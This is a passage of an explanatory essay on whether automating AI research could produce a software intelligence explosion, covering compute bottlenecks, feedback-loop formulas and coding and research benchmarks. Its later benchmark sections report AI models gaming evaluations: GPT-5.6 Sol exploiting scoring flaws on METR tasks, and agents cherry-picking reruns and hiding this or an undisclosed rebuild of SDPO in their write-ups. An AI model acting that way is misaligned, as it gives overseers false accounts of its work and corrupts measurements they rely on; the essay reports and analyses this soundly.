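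The need for large experiments makes the problem worse, because some techniques work on large models but fail on small ones. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A researcher who had tested the idea only on a small model might have dropped it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, raises the possibility that much of the measured software progress came from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. If so, some of the progress that seems to come from better research came from having more chips, and adding engineers without adding chips would not repeat it.

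Some forecasters assume that compute is the limit on AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does so mainly because the assumption is plausible and keeps the model simple. The forecast holds only as long as that assumption does. Extra engineers would add nothing in the model, but this follows from the assumption and isn't evidence that they would add nothing in practice.

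### How more labour could stretch the chips

Davidson doubts that the manufacturing figure applies. The studies behind such estimates usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, far less than a thousandfold. They also tend to measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make better use of an abundant input, and a workforce of fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in weeks.

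The most direct way around a shortage of chips is to run smaller experiments. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time usually limits small experiments more than compute does, so virtual engineers could run many more of them. Whether this would help depends on how often a result on a small model holds for a large one. The extra engineers could also help find the smallest size at which a test is still informative.

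Virtual engineers could also choose experiments better. One interviewee thought a few experiments produce most of the value. If so, a laboratory could save a great deal of compute by skipping the rest. Another replied that people are already good at choosing, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Aschenbrenner's tenfold gain from each experiment depends on the first view being closer to the truth.

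Fewer bugs would also help, though perhaps less than expected, because laboratories usually start with small models, so bugs waste little time in the largest experiments. The bigger gain may come from avoiding mistakes where researchers run an experiment properly but later realise it answered the wrong question. One interviewee thought avoiding such mistakes would make research significantly more efficient.

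Faster workers also avoid much of the parallelisation penalty. In Forethought's scenario, the 900-fold increase in labour comes from 30 times as many workers thinking 30 times as fast. If the penalty applies only to the number of workers, this counts as a 164-fold increase, while 900 times as many workers at ordinary speed would count as only a 30-fold increase. With σ at 1 and a at 0.5, research input rises about 13-fold with the fast workers and 5.5-fold with the ordinary-speed workers. With σ at 0.5, it roughly doubles either way. Even then, fast workers could watch every experiment as it runs and stop the hopeless ones early.

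Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the laboratory can test twice as many models of that quality. A sceptic could object that the useful tests are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson replies that laboratories can run fewer such tests than ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress hasn't slowed down. That is a good point, but he is not confident that the number of large tests has fallen within individual companies. One commenter on his essay suggested that a company could have kept the number steady by spending more on these tests as its models grew.

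Another commenter on Davidson's essay noted that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, the commenter argued, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and the share of companies' spending that went to compute should have fallen as chips got cheaper, but it had risen. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula, but a weaker one if the scarce input is large experiments, whose number has changed much less.

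The same commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would surely make progress much more slowly, perhaps ten times more slowly. If labour matters that much below OpenAI's level, the commenter reasoned, it would be a strange coincidence for it to stop mattering just above. Davidson replied that the weaker company would leave chips idle for lack of people to use them, whereas researchers at real companies keep asking for more compute, which suggests that compute already holds them back to some extent. He still thought the example was probably the strongest argument against the view that large experiments set a hard limit.

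Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He suggests that the exact value within this range hardly matters in the early stages, while labour is up to a thousand times its human level. But with his weights and a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of about 10-fold at one end of the range and 32-fold at the other. His argument also relies partly on his judgement that unlimited superhuman labour producing a speed-up of less than tenfold is implausible. The lowest guesses in Forethought's interviews suggest that some researchers might disagree, although those researchers were imagining workers of only human ability.

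### An experiment that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and old data, and should run experiments instead. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. They would also test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, since compute is less of a bottleneck if small tests can be trusted.

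Estimating σ requires varying labour as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both or, more cheaply, using AI agents as the labour. An even cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labour hardly distinguishes one elasticity from another. With a at 0.5 and compute held fixed, it would multiply research input by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.41 if σ is 1, and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and no manager could reliably tell those results apart. With a hundred times the labour, the multiples would be about 2, 10 and 30. Few companies could hire that many more people for an experiment, but they could run that many more agents.

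A laboratory could give each of its teams the same goal, such as reaching a fixed test score with as little training compute as possible. Some teams would get a hundred times as many agents, some ten times as many chips, some both, and some neither. If the extra agents helped much more on teams that also got extra chips, that would be evidence of a compute bottleneck.

The result would still depend on the quality of the agents. If they wrote good code but chose poor experiments, adding them might achieve little even with plenty of compute. A trial lasting a few weeks could also miss gains that appear only after teams learn to organise so many workers. Testing whether small-scale results hold at full scale takes enough compute to train a leading model, and Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations have that much.

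## Whether faster research would keep accelerating itself

Suppose a laboratory adds a million virtual engineers and its software progress becomes ten times as fast. If nothing else changes, that speed-up happens once. Progress keeps getting faster only if the better software lets the laboratory run more virtual engineers on the same chips or makes each of them more capable. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is larger.

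### The feedback loop as a formula

Call the level of software A, and measure it so that doubling A doubles the research labour a laboratory gets from its chips. Economists often write the growth rate of a technology as

$$g = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here g is the percentage by which software improves each month, L is the effective number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ captures the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 0.6, doubling L makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers progress about 30% more slowly each time A doubles.

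Once AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β).

- If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes just over three.
- If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 15% more time than the last, and the tenth takes about 21 months.

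So progress accelerates when λ/β is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Researchers call this ratio the returns to research, or r. It is 1.2 in the first example and 0.75 in the second.

A shortage of chips can also stop the acceleration. If research compute stays fixed, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, and labour has a weight of one half, then labour's exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The first example then also slows by about 15% per doubling, even though ideas are no harder to find.

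If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, each further 1% rise in labour adds less to research input as the workforce grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% rise initially adds 0.5%, but once labour has grown tenfold, it adds only about 0.09%. Epoch AI argues, in a passage quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, that if labour and compute are complements, software can drive an acceleration only until compute becomes the bottleneck.

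If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues, the number of useful experiments could double when A doubles, and the exponent would return to 0.6.

### What past research suggests about the returns

Eth and Davidson illustrate the tipping point with AI systems that write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the laboratory can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need only a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress holds steady when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

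To find out which case is realistic, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew. Their r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It corresponds to λ/β in the formula, with no parallelisation penalty. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean if AI did all the research.

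| Field | r | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 39% shorter |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 41% shorter |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields, but the estimate for that field ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable because it compares a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and most programmers don't invent algorithms.

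They then adjust the estimates upwards. Better training methods multiply with other improvements, such as better tools around the model, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. Entirely new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, so they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware.

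That range allows for either outcome. Eth and Davidson still think an explosion is "at least decently likely" after full automation, but their view depends heavily on the upward adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements. Without them, the same halving for fixed hardware lowers the computer vision estimate of r from 1.4 to 0.7, and progress slows down.

There is some evidence that growing hardware helped produce the past gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their hardware kept growing, and that with fixed hardware they would look for other methods, as academics with few chips already do.

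Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. In the accelerating example above, where the first doubling takes six months, it improves only fourfold. So over the first year, the initial speed-up can matter more than whether progress is accelerating.

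Some of that speed-up would only replace what hardware contributes today. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If compute stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its current pace.

### Why the model cannot hold forever

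When r is above 1, the formula predicts infinite progress in a finite time. In the accelerating example, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.6, then 5.2, and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into about seven and a half years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He compares the formula to an exponential model of population growth, which can fit the data well for a long time before overcrowding stops the growth. The formula could likewise describe a large part of an intelligence explosion and then fail.

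A fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the software, so r must eventually fall. Eth and Davidson think this limit is probably far above human ability. One reason is that people were just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. Another is that training the first fully automated researchers will probably take far more computation than a human brain does by adulthood. This suggests that large improvements are possible, but r could fall below 1 long before AI reaches the limit.

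Ord's own objection is that the formula treats feedback as continuous, when in practice it often comes in steps. A laboratory builds a model, uses it for research, and then builds the next one. He calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, any finite period contains only finitely many generations, so growth can't become infinite in that time, no matter how much each generation improves.

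Progress can still accelerate under those conditions. If every generation takes three months but the gains are twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold, software improves 64-fold in nine months. Ord shows that models with realistic steps normally produce this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never infinite.

Training takes up much of the time needed to produce each new generation of models. Eth and Davidson note that pretraining a leading model can occupy large data centres for several months, but they argue that a laboratory can shorten the cycle by using part of each software improvement to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

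This works only while training runs keep getting shorter. If the first takes two months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the runs together take less than 20 months, however many there are. But checking that a new model works and putting it into use also take time, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. Shorter runs also use up efficiency gains that could have gone into better models.

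A laboratory can improve its virtual engineers without building a new model, by giving them better tools or instructions or by training an existing model a little further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore measures the whole delay between an improvement in AI's capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. Its model also allows for some of the potential gain not being realized.

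### Whether the loop is strong enough today

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI had already reached the point where its progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute, stopped growing.

They describe several channels. In the main one, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms. Past discoveries also make the next ones easier or harder to find. In addition, more capable models bring in money, which pays for more chips and data. They leave this economic channel out of their calculation, partly for simplicity and partly because it works more slowly. The calculation goes as follows:

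1. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. This implies an r of about 1, so research input has to double whenever efficiency doubles, just to keep up the pace.
2. Doubling a model's training compute raises its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
3. Research input must therefore double for every 4.5 points of capability, or rise by about 15% per point.
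4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave no uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end, research productivity rose by about 9% per point.

At 9% per point, doubling efficiency would raise research input by only about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough", although it seemed to be strengthening.

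The 9% figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. The fourfold uplift comes from Anthropic engineers' estimates in a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also applies only to labour. With a labour weight of one half, a fourfold uplift in labour only doubles research input, which reduces the 9% to about 4% per point.

But an average can hide a recent change. Suppose uplift rose from nothing to twofold over the first 12 points, and from twofold to fourfold over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but the most recent gain would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

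The 15% threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research input still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research input may now be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

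The inputs are too uncertain for the calculation to establish which side of the threshold the laboratories were on. The calculation also predates METR's November finding of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributed mostly to AI. That finding is a good reason not to treat the September result as current, though it doesn't prove that the acceleration can sustain itself without more chips and staff.

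Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the loop could pass the threshold only briefly. If two parts of the training process each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law implies that it can at most halve the total compute needed, so progress would be quick at first and then stall. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when it makes existing code run faster. It might improve much more at such work than at things that are harder to measure.

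### The September 2026 warning

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, from the same month, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues (2026) make the case for taking an explosion seriously. They argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say preliminary evidence suggests this could compress years of progress into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

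The paper cites Cunningham and colleagues' result that the gains from automation are still below the threshold for an explosion, and adds that newer systems are probably approaching it.

Chan and colleagues use the same feedback formula to estimate how fast progress could become. They take their figures from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging across these areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what now takes a year would take five weeks.

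The value of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas a parallelisation penalty would make it less than twice as fast. This is probably because computing power grew alongside the workforce, so the estimate attributes to researchers gains that came partly from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make r too high. Even with the same r, a λ of 0.6 would lengthen the 17 months to about three years.

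Their calculation is also conservative because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial speed-up from full automation. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, progress would become ten times as fast in less than four months.

The evidence for r is also thin. For two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. The estimates also measure efficiency in training models, but the number of virtual engineers depends on how efficiently laboratories can run them. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar.

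Retraining makes the 17-month figure harder to believe. By the end of that period, software would be doubling about every two weeks. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Software would double six or seven times during a three-month run, so most of the improvements would have to reach the virtual engineers without a new model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

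They are similarly careful about other bottlenecks. They call the evidence on compute mixed, relying on Whitfill and Wu's results. They note that AI can generate and check its own training examples in mathematics and coding, but may have to wait for slow experiments in fields such as biology. For tasks that are hard for AI, they rely on a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could still produce an explosion. They have no measurements of which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks would slow progress.

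Companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues need the same figures for their calculation, but found almost no data on the cost of running AI workers.

Chan and colleagues estimate how soon automation might arrive by extrapolating from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, they expect AI to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative.

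The result depends on which trend continues. If the time horizon were one working day in September 2026 and doubled every three months, it would reach 128 working days, or about six months of work, by June 2028. If it doubled every seven months, as it did earlier, it would reach only eight working days. Even the faster trend would help AI research only if success on METR's tasks carries over to real projects, and Chan and colleagues caution that AI systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive.

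## Benchmarks of coding and research ability

The argument about a million virtual engineers assumes that AI systems can do engineering and research at the level of an expert. The most direct test is to give models tasks that people have also done and count how many the models finish. METR's time horizons, which Chan and colleagues extrapolated to mid-2028, come from tests of this kind.

### How METR measures a time horizon

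METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to work as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates.

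Some of the tasks come from *RE-Bench* (2025), a set of seven research engineering problems on which 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Most of the other tasks are shorter.

An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half. The number k determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

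In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On a logistic curve in log task length that fits both figures (slope k of about 0.58), the model would succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

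The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that estimate isn't reliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The 80% horizon can also be misleading, because the curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

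A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A laboratory with many virtual engineers could keep retrying the tasks that the model sometimes completes, provided it could recognise a successful attempt, but extra copies of the same model would not help with the tasks it always fails.

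### From seconds to days

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. Most of the figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from an older version of METR's task suite, so it isn't strictly comparable with those around it.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
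| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours or more |

Horizons at 80% success are consistently much shorter than those at 50%. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. In March it corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered the 50% estimate to about 12 hours.

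In its original paper, from March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon would become about three times as long at the first rate and about 17 times as long at the second.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

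METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to one half. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite took people eight hours or more, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee notes that this left it unclear whether progress had sped up or the measurement was just noisy.

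When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The result excited people anyway, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* in Faster, Please!

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored instead of doing the work. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The larger number is about 24 times the smaller, or four and a half doublings.

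METR also tried leaving those attempts out, but this removed the data it most needed, from several of the longest tasks. The estimate became 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. R&D World quotes METR as saying it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

There is no clearly right way to score a task on which a model cheated. Scoring it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. But for a laboratory that wants to use the model as an engineer, a cheated task is usually a failure, and possibly worse than an ordinary failure if nobody notices.

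METR (2026) concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR discloses that OpenAI had to review and approve the report before publication.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new horizon for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, which is slower than the January estimate but much faster than the one from 2025.

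METR's update found that models could finish a week of work but did much worse on new tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI systems, a fairly ordinary piece of AI research that its own staff do, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

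### How set tasks differ from a job

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so that people and models can start on equal terms. An employee usually starts with months of knowledge about the project. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Somebody who already knows the code might finish the task much sooner, so a model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a week.

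Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. METR rated its longer tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale, and the average was 3.2. No task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks, and later that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

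Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no substantive evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He points out that the tasks involve no other agents to work or compete with, rarely limit resources, and seldom penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. These are good reasons not to treat a horizon as a literal number of working hours. But they don't explain the growth in horizons from minutes to days, since older models failed equally tidy tasks.

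A better alternative explanation for some of the growth is that laboratories train their models on similar work. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay about METR's first suite, notes that the suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time. Solving one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen the horizon. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or exercises in training models, which OpenAI had publicly said it was targeting. Laboratories want models that are good at such work whether or not they care about METR's chart. Training for it may have made the horizon grow faster than ability at other kinds of work.

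Results from inside OpenAI support that suspicion. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If a model had a 40-hour horizon and its success rate fell with task length as it did for Opus 4.5, METR's formula would predict about 80% success on tasks of that length.

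In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. The different ways of counting hours may explain some of the gap, because OpenAI's staff know their own systems and METR's contractors started without that knowledge, but probably not all of it. In any case, OpenAI's figures are the better guide to how much work a virtual engineer could take over at OpenAI today.

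Neither figure converts directly into uplift. METR explains that one would also need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its work and coding by hand.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench

Automatic scoring can be wrong, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, which was the most popular coding benchmark for a long time. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, and the benchmark runs tests to see if it works.

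In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the problems, which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82, or a sixth of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These faults make high scores hard to interpret, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects a good engineer's solution. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

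SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, also grades fixes by running tests, so its scores likewise depend on tests that accept every correct solution.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic uses a test closer to its own work, in which a model is given code that trains a small language model and asked to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, made the code about 3 times as fast. Mythos Preview, less than a year later, made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

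Speed-ups multiply, so a person who gained a factor of four every four to eight hours would reach a 52-fold speed-up after roughly 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take longer, because the easy improvements come first. Mythos Preview therefore did work that might take a good engineer several days, on a kind of task that AI laboratories need done.

But Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times as fast. The speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run.

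METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the easy gains are already gone. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models a version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 improving it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise.

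METR's very uncertain estimate is that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, so Opus 4.8's gain would take a person about three working days. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. He praised one clever low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5. Two of the most active contributors told METR that most of their own time went into ideas that failed.

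### InnovationEval

AI research involves inventing new methods as well as improving the engineering of existing ones, and until recently there was little testing of whether AI could invent them. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 research tasks on language models, such as building and filtering datasets, that take an agent from a hypothesis to an analysis of the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test with a more demanding comparison, for which Epoch AI published early results in October 2026. It tests whether an AI system can invent something as useful as a recent human invention it has never seen.

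The hidden invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of improving a language model after pretraining. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model often learns only whether its whole answer was right or wrong. SDPO shows the model feedback on its attempt, such as an error message, and measures how this changes the model's predictions for each word of the answer. It then trains the model to make those better predictions without the feedback.

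Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither knew about SDPO or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used for AI training, which is equivalent to running eight chips for about 16 days. The agents had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results themselves.

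Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. But it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the techniques after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

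Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. After struggling to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If random variation gives a useless method's scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. The agents recognised in their reasoning that picking the best runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

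GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the project, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it too, but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and even then no model matched the original result. This suggests that the agents have trouble both thinking of a new method and making it work.

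The test covers only one invention and very few attempts, and it lacks a human comparison on equal terms. SDPO is an idea that worked, and researchers discard many ideas before publishing one that does, so a good human researcher given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions would quite likely have failed to match it. InnovationEval shows that these models could not reliably produce a successful research project, but it doesn't show how far below a typical researcher they are. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

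### Improving a score and inventing a method

Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up and Sol's 15% both came from tasks where the goal was a better score. The results differ so much partly because an agent learns more from each attempt at speeding up code than from each attempt at finding a new training technique. After changing some slow code, the agent can run it and soon see whether the change helped. It can keep the good changes and undo the bad ones, so even a modest idea contributes something. Testing a new training technique takes a whole training run, and the result is noisy. A good idea with a bug in it may score no better than a bad idea, so the agent has to judge whether to repair it or drop it.

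Known techniques also help more with speeding up slow code than with InnovationEval. Programmers have written a great deal about code optimization, and a model trained on that writing can try many techniques in turn. InnovationEval starts from a strong baseline that already includes many of the standard methods. The NanoGPT speedrun lies between the two. Its results can be measured quickly and clearly, but few easy improvements remain, and the gains were real but small.

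Laboratories' training methods probably widen the gap. Reinforcement learning suits work that a computer can check, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where results may take months to appear and people may disagree about them. The same weakness showed up when agents tried to write two whole research papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that human experts rejected both.

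The benchmarks support much of the first premise for engineers. AI systems can often complete well-specified engineering tasks that take a person hours or days, and on some they do better than a skilled engineer. They are still unreliable, so a laboratory would need good automatic checks to use very many of them. Where it has such checks, virtual engineers could take over a lot of coding and optimisation.

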